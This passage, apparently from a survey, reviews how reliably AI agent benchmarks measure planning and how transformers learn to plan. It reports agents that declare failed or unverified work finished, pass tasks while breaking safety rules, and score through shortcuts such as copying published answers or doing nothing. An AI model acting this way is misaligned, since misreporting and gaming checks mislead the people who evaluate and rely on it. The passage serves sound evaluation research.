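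Evaluators have to estimate an agent's chance of passing each task from a limited number of attempts. If an agent passes a task 18 times in 20, the obvious estimate of its chance of passing eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. This tends to be too high, because raising an uncertain rate to the eighth power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. An unbiased estimate is the share of possible groups of eight attempts that contain no failure. Of the 125,970 ways to choose eight attempts from the 20, 43,758 avoid both failures, which gives about 35%.

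In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each ThinkingBox task. They mostly use the simpler estimate, which puts GPT-5.4's pass^20 at 30.6%, but the model passed all 20 attempts on only 128 of the 507 tasks (25.2%). The table therefore gives the number of tasks each model passed on all 20 attempts.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
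|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average but differ greatly in consistency. Kimi-K3 solved nearly all the tasks at least once (476), but it solved only 68 every time. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks at least once but was far more consistent on those it could solve.

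GPT-6 Astra's greater consistency doesn't establish that it plans and Kimi-K3 gets lucky, since an agent with a fixed routine is also consistent, as Agent M was on routine rebookings. Training can also change consistency quickly. Jaloza reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning, on tasks outside the benchmark, raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B passed every time from 38 to 107, while its average success rose only from 51.7% to 60.8%. The trained model left the $1,450 booking alone in all 20 attempts. It may have learned to weigh the policy before acting or formed a habit of stopping before it changes a booking, and the test doesn't show which.

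Repeated attempts make failures easier to interpret. If an agent solves a task in 12 attempts out of 20, the task is within its ability and something went wrong in the other eight. A single failed run is much harder to interpret. Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied programs that read a coding agent's partial run and predict whether it will fail. The programs scored about 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on how hard other models found the task scored 0.92. The programs had mostly learned which tasks were hard and which models were weak, and could not pick out the runs that had gone wrong.

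### Failed runs that look finished

Li and colleagues also examined how many failures a weaker scorer would have missed. Across 12 of the models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. In 80.9% of the failed runs, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67.2% of the failed runs, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error. These 53,697 runs, about 44% of all runs, looked finished but failed the final check.

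Even so, some of the calls in them were faulty. Li and colleagues sorted failures by what they could observe, and in their main analysis an average of 79.9% of each model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Many agents evidently hit a problem, made other calls and ended the conversation as if nothing had happened.

Some of those failures began with a bad choice of action, although the label "tool usage" suggests bad execution. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an administration system asked for permission to make changes. The agent looked up the policy, which said to treat a change of level as a new access request, but it tried to grant the access directly. The call was well formed, but it was the wrong action, and the tool returned a message that the employee already had access. Li and colleagues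 also apply the labels in a fixed order, with tool errors first, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong update is counted only as a tool error. They rightly describe the labels as diagnostics, not unique causes.

Some failures have little to do with either planning or tool use. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.1 Codex scored below the older GPT-5 Codex. In Transluce's own runs, the newer model was 11.4 percentage points behind, but it also ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, it was 7 points ahead. The instructions never mentioned a time limit, so the agents could not have planned for it. (Leaving out the slow tasks also changes the mix of tasks, so the 7-point lead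 isn't a corrected score for the whole benchmark.)

For 477 of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox, the check doesn't cover what the agent told the customer, so an agent can do the work, describe it wrongly and still pass. The simulated customer always cooperates and never changes their mind. Each task has a single correct final state, so the benchmark excludes requests that a company could reasonably resolve in more than one way.

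### Where agents stand in late 2026

The best agents score close to the maximum on clearly specified office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked only from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway.

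Everyday requests in a messy workspace are harder. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. The agents had to handle disordered files and conflicting data sources, and the scorer graded correctness and safety. Across 53,100 runs, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 62.5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 61.4% for about a sixth of the cost. Average success varied little by harness, from 42.9% to 45.2%.

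GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on one suite, 62.5% on another and 58.3% on ThinkingBox. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since the office tasks seem to give partial credit and the other two suites require complete success. The rest is harder to attribute to planning. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of ShellBench failures involved leaving out information, which the agent had already collected in 87% of those cases. Omitting a figure the agent has already found is an error in execution rather than planning, like losing track of a running total.

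Rubio-Licht also gives two figures for GPT-6 Astra from repeated tests, 75% and 49%. The first is probably the share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts, and the second the share it completed all three times. If so, it completed about a quarter of the tasks in only one or two of the three attempts.

A scorer that checks only for a correct result will also pass runs that break safety rules. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that of the 26,151 runs that met the requirements for correctness, 2,589 (nearly 10%) broke a safety rule.

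### What a long time horizon shows

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

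A time horizon of 16 hours is strong evidence that a model can complete long tasks. An agent that can't recover from mistakes needs about 99.8% accuracy per action to finish a 300-action task half the time. So an agent that succeeds this often either gets almost every action right or notices and repairs its mistakes. Both abilities are valuable, and a test that takes people five minutes is not enough to establish either.

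It is weaker evidence about how the agent succeeds, because hours of human work, like a count of steps, don't measure how far ahead anyone has to think. ThinkingBox is a small example of how poorly a task's length can predict its difficulty. Its hotel tasks need 8.8 actions on average and its car insurance tasks need 4.7, but models had an average success rate of 39.6% on hotel tasks and 33.2% on insurance tasks. Retail tasks need about as many actions as insurance tasks, but the average success rate on them was 58.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures, though the retail policy is also much shorter than the insurance one.

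Mistakes are also easier to undo in software tasks than in the airline tasks. A coding agent can usually make a change, run the tests, read the error and reverse the change, so it can finish a long task by correcting itself often, without looking far ahead. Ten plausible actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try, so something must be guiding the agent's choices towards the goal. That could be planning during the task or habits from training. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between the two, because a familiar 16-hour task counts as much as a new one.

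A long-task benchmark would be more informative about planning if it recorded how often the agent reversed its own work. It would also help to include tasks in which an early action is permanent and its drawback appears only later, such as changing a ticket that the airline will change only once.

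## How often do agent benchmarks score the wrong thing?

Many agent benchmarks, including some that AI companies cite when they release a model, have unreliable scorers, faulty tasks or both. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

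The checklist is based on the known faults of 17 widely used agent benchmarks, established practice in software testing, and the researchers' own experience of building benchmarks. The 17 came from a collection of 78 benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards at academic conferences. Items on the checklist include whether the software clears old data before each task, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether the scorer accepts every correct final state. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. The ten benchmarks covered software repair, database queries, computer security, machine learning, websites, desktop programs, general assistance and customer service.

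### Passing by doing nothing

The customer service suite was τ-bench, which scores an agent mainly by the final state of a database. Some of its customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then identical to the original, so an agent that does nothing leaves the right records. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

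An agent that left the records alone in every one of those impossible tasks would have scored at least 38%. The GPT-4o agent scored lower, so it must have made changes in some of them that it should have refused.

Repeated attempts don't expose the problem either. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any *k*.

The flaw could add at most 38% to an agent's score, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as overestimating performance by that amount. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and explains this to the customer deserves to pass. But the database would look the same if the agent had crashed on startup. It would help to publish separate scores for possible and impossible tasks, along with the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten suites, only GAIA, the general assistance suite, came with a trivial agent's score.

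### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

People have to fill in the checklist by hand, which takes expertise and time. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (May 2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used AI agents for a similar job. They audited benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model releases, along with others from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out benchmarks whose scoring is inherently subjective.

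One agent downloads a benchmark's files and puts the tasks into a common format. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads each task's instructions, reference answer and scoring code. It looks for instructions that leave out something essential, environments that lack something the task requires, and scorers that reject good answers or accept bad ones. Its guidelines include a thought experiment about whether most of five competent developers would produce a passing solution if they had the instructions but couldn't see the tests. A fault is minor if they could work out what was wanted with some effort, and major if expertise wouldn't help. A clear but very hard task counts as sound.

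The auditor reported major faults in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%. In the 23 suites classed as testing agents and tool use, the rate of major faults was slightly lower, at 20.6%, and another 20.3% of tasks had only minor faults. Fault rates varied widely between suites.

| Suite | Setting | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
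| τ²-bench (telecom) | Customer service | 114 | 0 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command line | 89 | 5 | 19 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop programs | 369 | 60 | 75 |
| TheAgentCompany | Simulated office | 100 | 34 | 27 |
| Toolathlon | Many different tools | 108 | 44 | 47 |

The auditor also makes mistakes. When experts reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all its major findings, the share of tasks with a major fault would be nearer 19% than 26%, though this correction is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent suites and a task can have several findings. The auditor also misses faults. In a test where it could also read records of agents' runs, it exactly identified 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately fixed, and partly identified three more.

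*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ²-bench, gives some independent support to the clean result for the telecom tasks. It repaired 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks because the originals were invalid, but found nothing to repair among the 114 telecom tasks.

Careful human review can miss defects in a benchmark. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already checked over several rounds. The audit found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed them all. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution read another. In another, the instructions called for drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecules, but the scorer searched for their ordinary names. Tu and colleagues suggest that task authors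 become attached to their own solution and stop noticing what they haven't written down. Fresh readers can also help before release. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer service suite with emotional customers, found that 101 of its 580 tasks needed correction before inclusion.

Faults of this kind affect published scores, but it is hard to say by how much. When Wang and colleagues left out every task with a major or minor fault, average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by just under ten points. On Terminal-Bench 2, one agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 moved from eleventh place to fourth.

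Those higher figures aren't corrected scores, because removing tasks that an agent failed raises its score whether the tasks were faulty or merely difficult. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and an auditor removes ten that it failed, its score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%. The auditor behind these figures could see which runs had failed, so it may have been biased toward blaming the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that it also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed. This makes it less likely that the auditor simply flagged whatever agents failed, but it doesn't show that every failure it removed was caused by a faulty task.

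### Replaying failed runs

Another way to check a scorer is to watch what the agent did. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues replayed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these runs, agents operated websites or desktop programs. Two AI models from different companies reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning in every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those where the models disagreed.

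They concluded that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were wrongly labeled as failures. In 16 cases the agent had done what the task asked, and in seven the task was broken. One WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the scorer rejected the list. An OSWorld task involved the computer's battery percentage, although the virtual machine had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into broken search engines and tests meant to block bots.

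The sample is too small to rank the benchmarks. WebArena had the highest rate of correct work marked as failure, at 21.7%, but that is only 5 runs out of 23, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 42%. The reviewers found no such errors in 24 runs of WorkArena, a suite of office tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The combined rate also depends on the reviewer. Across the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, estimates from the two models and two human groups ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

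An error rate among failures is also much larger than the resulting error in a score. Suppose an agent scores 60% and 21.7% of its recorded failures should have been counted as successes. Failures make up 40% of its runs, so the correction adds 0.4 × 21.7, or about 9 points. For an agent that scores 90%, it adds about 2 points. Correcting for any undeserved passes would lower the score, but this audit can't be used to estimate them because it includes only failures.

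Dong and colleagues also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. They classed 43 (35%) as failures of planning or specification, but in 18 of those the agent broke a stated requirement, which can happen without bad planning. In the largest single group, 36 runs, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "All results" 27 times while the page stayed the same. The two AI reviewers agreed much less about causes than about whether a failure was genuine, so these counts are only a rough guide to how often planning is the problem.

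### Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them

A scorer can fail an agent that succeeded or pass one that didn't. If *p* is an agent's true success rate, *a* is the share of real successes that the scorer marks as failures, and *b* is the share of real failures that it marks as passes, the expected score is

*S* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a benchmark wrongly fails 10% of successful runs and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that succeeds 30% of the time scores 34%. The true gap of 60 points shrinks to 48. False failures lower strong agents' scores the most because those agents have more successes that can be misjudged. False passes raise weak agents' scores the most because they have more failures. At a true success rate of 50%, the two errors cancel, so the score is correct even though 10% of the verdicts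 are wrong.

A benchmark with a wrong reference answer can fail an agent that did the task correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who wanted to cancel two reservations and asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Two flights remained, at $402 and $306. The agent cancelled the right reservations and reported $708. The reference answer was $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel, so the benchmark failed the agent even though it had left the database in the correct state.

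Changes to websites can also make a benchmark underestimate agents. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. They estimated that this understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points. But the broken tasks were 28% of the total, so an agent would lose that much only if it could otherwise have solved all of them.

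False passes often come from checks that are too loose. In KernelBench, the task is to write fast code for graphics processors. Its tests used random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. With broader tests, the share of programs that counted as correct fell by about 31 percentage points. One WebArena task was to find how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. An agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model acting as judge accepted it. WebArena also makes the opposite error, sometimes rejecting a correct list.

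False passes are a more serious problem than false failures for a claim that agents can plan, because the passes are the evidence for it. But false failures may affect some agents more than others. The eight that Dong and colleagues found in OSWorld came from valid solutions that its checks didn't cover. An agent that works out its own route is more likely to produce such a solution than one that follows the usual procedure, so a narrow scorer could penalise planning in particular.

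### Routes around the task

An agent can sometimes score well without the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure, even when the question is clear and the reference answer is correct. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the term protocol validity for this problem. The protocol is the whole test procedure: what the agent can read, which tools it has, what it can change, what feedback it gets and how the scorer gives credit. It is valid if the agent can't succeed without the intended ability.

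For example, a task may be meant to test whether an agent can derive a scientific result, but if the agent can find the published answer, the task tests search instead. This doesn't require breaking a rule, because searching may be allowed. An agent can also get undeserved credit without any strategy, as when a scorer gives credit for an empty submission to an agent that failed to produce anything. τ-bench similarly gave credit to an agent that did nothing.

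To treat a score as misleading, Shao and colleagues require an available shortcut and evidence that it affected the result and that the scorer gave credit for it. An empty submission that earns credit meets this test, even though the agent did nothing. Where possible, they measure the inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

They used a language model to look for such evidence in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of runs with a problem ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on Frontier Science, a set of research questions where agents often found the source paper and copied from it. These figures don't give an overall rate because, for five of the benchmarks, the audit covered only runs that already looked suspicious, and the Frontier Science runs had all passed. In 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled by hand, the model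 flagged 31 for copying and was right about 29, but it missed nine other cases.

The effect on scores can be large. Frontier Science runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for the rest. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two groups of runs, such as how persistently the agent worked, although Shao and colleagues present the full 0.447 as the effect of removing access to the answer. Rerunning the same agent on the same questions without the papers would give a better estimate of that effect.

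### What repair can fix

Benchmark builders can correct a wrong total, replace a dead website with a saved copy, supply a missing file or rewrite an unclear instruction. They can also change a scorer that accepts only one of several good answers so that it accepts the others. This need not be expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that their audit costs about $0.60 per task, so auditing a suite of 500 tasks would cost about $300, though experts would still have to check the findings.

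Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to fix CVE-Bench, a computer security benchmark, and removed a 33-percentage-point overestimate of agent performance. Shortcuts are harder to remove permanently than wrong answers in an answer key, because a stronger agent may find one that earlier agents never used. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scorer change.

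But audits mostly check whether a task is clear, solvable and correctly scored, and a task can meet all three criteria without requiring any planning. The automated auditor would find nothing wrong with a request to rename a file. Even the checklist is hard to apply when the question is which ability a task requires. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing result as an example of poor task validity, yet in their completed assessment they give τ-bench full marks on all ten task-validity items and record the flaw under outcome validity.

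A suite that scores every task correctly could still be useless as a test of planning. Its builders could show how much planning it requires by publishing the score of a greedy agent, which takes whatever step looks best at the moment, just as they could publish the score of an agent that does nothing. If the greedy agent passes 80 tasks out of 100, only the other 20 can distinguish it from an agent that plans ahead.

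## Why would a learned planner depend on what its training data covered?

To do better than a greedy agent, a planner needs information about where each step leads. A language model can learn this in training or work it out during the task, by reasoning or by trying actions. Most of the theory is about what a model learns in training. Researchers train small models on problems they generate themselves, so they have every training example and can predict from the data which new problems a model will solve.

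### Planning as finding a path

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as finding a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by one-way arrows (edges). Each node stands for a situation, and each edge for an action that turns one situation into another. In Blocksworld, a node is an arrangement of blocks and an edge is a legal move. A valid plan is a path along existing edges from the start to the goal.

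The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on example paths through a graph. Each example lists the source node, the target node and then the path between them. In the test, the model is given only a source and a target, and it writes a path one node at a time. The prompt doesn't describe the graph, so the model can use only what it learned about the graph in training.

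A planner can find a path to a target node in a graph without error if it has two tables. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of nodes with an edge from the first to the second. The reachability matrix has a 1 for each pair where the first node leads to the second through any number of edges. At each step, the planner picks a node that is adjacent to the current one and leads to the target. Wang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer could store both tables in its weights and follow this rule with an arbitrarily small chance of error.

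Training supplies only part of the tables. The observed adjacency matrix has a 1 for each edge that appears in a training path. The observed reachability matrix has a 1 for node *k* and target *t* if *k* appears anywhere after the source in a training path with target *t*.

The main theorem concerns a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that draws on earlier parts of the text. Wang and colleagues fixed its attention on the target, removed the information about word positions and the normalisation steps, and made the rest of the layer linear. If the current node is *i* and the target is *t*, this model chooses *k* as the next node with probability

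*P*(*k*) = exp(*M*(*i*,*k*) + *V*(*t*,*k*)) / Σ exp(*M*(*i*,*l*) + *V*(*t*,*l*)),

where the sum runs over all nodes *l*, and *M* and *V* are tables of learned weights. Suppose training includes steps from *i*, but none of them goes to *k*. The theorem shows that training then always pushes *M*(*i*,*k*) down. If some path does step from *i* to *k*, training pushes the weight back up once it has fallen far enough. The same holds for *V*, with targets in place of current nodes. *M* therefore comes to resemble the observed adjacency matrix, and *V* the observed reachability matrix. If a node leads to the target but no training path shows it, *V* treats that node much like one that leads nowhere.

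### A route the model can't put together

Suppose the training paths are A→B→C, C→D and A→E, and the query is A to D. The only route is A→B→C→D, and training includes every edge on it. But the only training path to D starts at C, and the observed reachability matrix leaves out each path's source. It therefore doesn't record that B or C leads to D. Its only entry for target D is D itself, because the matrix counts the last node on a path.

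The table gives each possible next node one point for an observed edge from A and one for observed reachability to D.

| Next node | Edge from A | Leads to D | Points | Points after adding F→B→C→D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B and E tie, so the model has no reason to prefer B. It may even write D straight after A, although there is no edge from A to D. Adding the path F→B→C→D to the training data puts B on a route to D and breaks the tie. If each point adds 5 to a node's score, the chance of choosing B rises from 33% to 98%. Trained weights are less regular than these, but without that path, any preference for B over E would have nothing to do with D.

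Adding only B→C→D would not be enough, because the model wouldn't learn from it that B leads to D. The weights that store which nodes lead to D are adjusted only for nodes the model has to predict, and the query already supplies B as the source. The model could then get from A to B and from B to D, but it still wouldn't have learned to go to B when asked for a path from A to D.

Wang and colleagues sort test queries by degree, roughly the distance from the source to the nearest node recorded as leading to the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on random graphs with 100 nodes. The training data included every edge, and longer paths for a tenth of the connected pairs of nodes.

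| Degree | Nearest node recorded as leading to the target | Added path that would give A to D this degree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source itself | G→A→B→C→D | 92.6% |
| 1 | One step from the source | F→B→C→D | 86.6% |
| 2 | Two steps away | B→C→D | 63.8% |
| 3 or more | Further away | None | 30.8% |

The model had seen every edge in training, so missing edges can't explain the fall in accuracy. The 30.8% accuracy doesn't show that the model sometimes joins routes, since a guess succeeds whenever it lands on a node that leads to the target. Overall accuracy was 89.3% because few test queries had a high degree, so drawing a benchmark's queries at random would produce that figure and hide the weakness.

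One of the *ALPINE* experiments, on Blocksworld, does not show this dependence on training data at all. Wang and colleagues trained models on the graph of all 73 arrangements of four blocks, using 80% of the possible pairs of start and goal. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was close to 100%, but none of those pairs had a degree of 2 or more.

### Training that gets past the limit

A different training method can improve these results. Zhong and colleagues trained models to predict nodes two or three steps ahead as well as the next one. The best of these models reached about 73% accuracy at degree 2 and 45% at degree 3 or more.

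The usual training objective, predicting only the next step, can keep a model from learning to plan even when the prompt contains the whole graph. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used graphs in which two paths leave a central node and the target lies at the end of one. Models trained to predict only the next node chose the right path 50% of the time, no better than chance. Models trained to predict one extra node reached 100%. In ordinary training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict every node after the first by following the only edge onwards. It therefore learns little about the first choice, the only one that requires looking ahead.

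*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general limit. Its models learned by ordinary next-token training (a token is a unit of text, here one node). They memorised every edge of a large graph in which many separate paths leave one centre, and were trained on complete paths to some of the endpoints. They then found paths of six to ten steps to other endpoints without written reasoning. Accuracy was perfect in some settings and far above chance in others. Nodes on the same path had developed similar internal representations, so the model could pick the first step that best matched the endpoint.

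So the limit in *ALPINE* depends on the training set-up and doesn't hold for transformers in general. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used favourable graphs, in which paths never meet again after leaving the centre. For large graphs, they also had to include each edge in both directions during training, whereas *ALPINE*'s paths run only forwards. The models trained by Noroozizadeh and colleagues still depended on training coverage, because they had memorised every edge they used.

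### Swapping parts that behave alike

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account that doesn't require a graph. Suppose the airline and ticket type determine a fee band, and the band and the days of notice determine the fee for changing a ticket. The training data contain the airline, ticket type, notice and fee, but not the band.

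In the training data, a Saver ticket on one airline has the same change fee as a Light ticket on another at one day's notice, and the two fees also match at seven days' notice. A learner can therefore treat the two tickets as interchangeable. If the data also include the Light fee at 30 days' notice, the learner can predict the Saver fee at 30 days, although that fee never appeared in training.

Chang and colleagues call two such parts functionally equivalent if they appear in at least *k* shared contexts in the training data (here, *k* = 2) and give the same result in each. A new case lies inside the coverage boundary if a chain of swaps between equivalent parts connects it to a training example. They define pattern matching as generalisation by these swaps alone, so it can't extend beyond the boundary. A program can compute the boundary from the training data without examining the model.

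The tests used tasks built from random tables, which contain no other regularity that could help. One model trained on 10,000 examples, with 50 possible values for each input. It learned new cases faster when more shared contexts supported the swap. Outside the boundary, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, no matter how long the model trained.

They also worked out how much data pattern matching needs. If each input in a two-step task like the fee example has *n* possible values, the training examples needed to get every new combination of familiar parts right grow roughly as *n*^*c*, where

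*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*.

If two shared contexts are enough, *c* is 2.25, and doubling the number of values multiplies the data needed by about 4.8. The measured exponent was 2.26 for two-step tasks and 2.58 for three-step tasks. It hardly changed as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not slow the growth in the data needed.

Swapping works badly when one input affects the result in two ways. If the ticket type also determines a separate service charge, two tickets in the same fee band may cost different amounts to change. On tasks with this structure, models failed to reach full accuracy under ordinary training even when the data contained about 80% of the possible combinations. The Lisbon trip is similar because the flight affects the total cost through both the change fee and the hotel bill. Chang and colleagues suggest this problem may partly explain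 why language models struggle with complex planning.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar places

An agent may have used every tool in training, but only at certain points in a task. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of operations, such as sorting a string and then keeping only its vowels, and tested them on new sequences. They propose measuring the mismatch by "module coverage", which is how well the training data represents each operation in the positions and combinations that the test uses.

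For each position, the measure compares how often each operation appears there in the test and in training. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

*D* = Σ *P*(test) × ln(*P*(test) / *P*(training)).

Suppose a hotel check comes first in 10% of training sequences and 50% of test sequences, and a flight search comes first in the rest. The divergence for the first position is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the frequencies matched, and infinite if some operation came first in test sequences but never in training sequences. The measure averages this divergence over all positions. A second measure does the same for pairs of neighbouring operations.

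Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence between positions grew, even in models trained to write out the result of each operation. How new a sequence was also depended on what it did as a whole, because two different sequences can amount to the same task. For example, sorting a string before finding its most common letter doesn't change the answer. Models that gave only the final answer scored close to zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and 70% to 80% when every test sequence had one. A test suite can therefore consist largely of familiar tasks even if none of its sequences appeared in training.

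### What imitation and exploration add

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, extend the graph theory to the two kinds of further training, SFT and RL. They assume that a model's next step depends only on the target and the current node. Under this assumption, the model that best fits the SFT data copies its frequencies. If 90 of 100 training steps from B towards D go to C and 10 go to G, the model chooses C 90% of the time.

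Copying is harmless when the data contain the right combination of target and current node, since every training path is valid. If a combination never occurs, any prediction fits the data equally well. The combination needed for the query from A to D is still missing after F→B→C→D is added, because no training path to D passes through A. The added path helps in *ALPINE* because the simplified transformer scores the current node and the target separately, then adds the scores. Success on a new query therefore depends on both what training covered and how the model combines what it has learned.

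In reinforcement learning (RL), the model proposes paths and a program rewards the valid ones. Wang and colleagues analyse policy gradient, the family of RL methods developers commonly use for language models. If a valid path earns 1 and any other earns 0, the basic version is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own successful attempts.

RL's advantage comes from exploration. Suppose one of the RL tasks is to find a path from A to D. A model that guesses between B and E will sometimes write A→B→C→D and earn the reward. That path shows that B leads to D, which the original data did not show, and nobody had to write the path for the model. In experiments with one-layer models, policy gradient raised accuracy on new queries, while more SFT on the old examples lowered it. *CARL* (2026) also reports better planning results from RL than from SFT, and notes that SFT data often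 give only one of several good solutions, which the model may simply memorise.

Exploration still depends on what the model can already do. If a task requires ten choices between two equally likely options and only one sequence works, random attempts succeed about once in 1,024 tries. With 30 such choices, they succeed about once in a billion. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend a model's abilities by building on tasks it sometimes solves, but the model learns little from tasks it never solves.

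Policy gradient training can also reduce the variety of routes a model takes. Suppose two valid routes start out equally likely and earn the same reward. Training favours neither on average, but each update strengthens whichever route the model happened to try, making it more likely next time. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the model makes only valid moves, its choices become less varied on average. In their experiments, the model ended up with one route for each pair of source and target. It still solved all its training tasks, but its accuracy on new ones fell.

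A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, again measured by KL divergence. This preserves variety but limits accuracy gains, so it works best when the original model is already fairly good.

Q-learning, an RL method that developers rarely use for language models, avoids the narrowing in theory. It learns a value for each possible next node. When it was rewarded only for a complete valid path, it failed almost completely. When it was rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for each step along a nonexistent edge, it learned which edges exist and which nodes can be reached from which, and it preserved several routes. But the proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, which is close to assuming complete coverage.

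### Models that reason or search

Current agents can do things that the models in these experiments couldn't. Most of the models answered without written reasoning, and in the graph experiments each situation was only a name, so there were no rules from which to work out the possible moves. A Blocksworld arrangement has parts, and four action rules determine every legal move, so a model that applies the rules can work out the moves from an arrangement that never appeared in training.

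The conclusion that a model can't join familiar routes is the one least likely to hold for a reasoning model. Asked for a path from A to D, a reasoning model can write that C leads to D, B leads to C and A leads to B, then put the steps in order. Each statement requires only one known edge. Working backwards can still fail, because a language model that has learned that B is a parent of A may not infer that A is a child of B. But the model can also search forwards, find that E is a dead end and return to A. The *ALPINE* paper leaves written reasoning and backtracking to future work.

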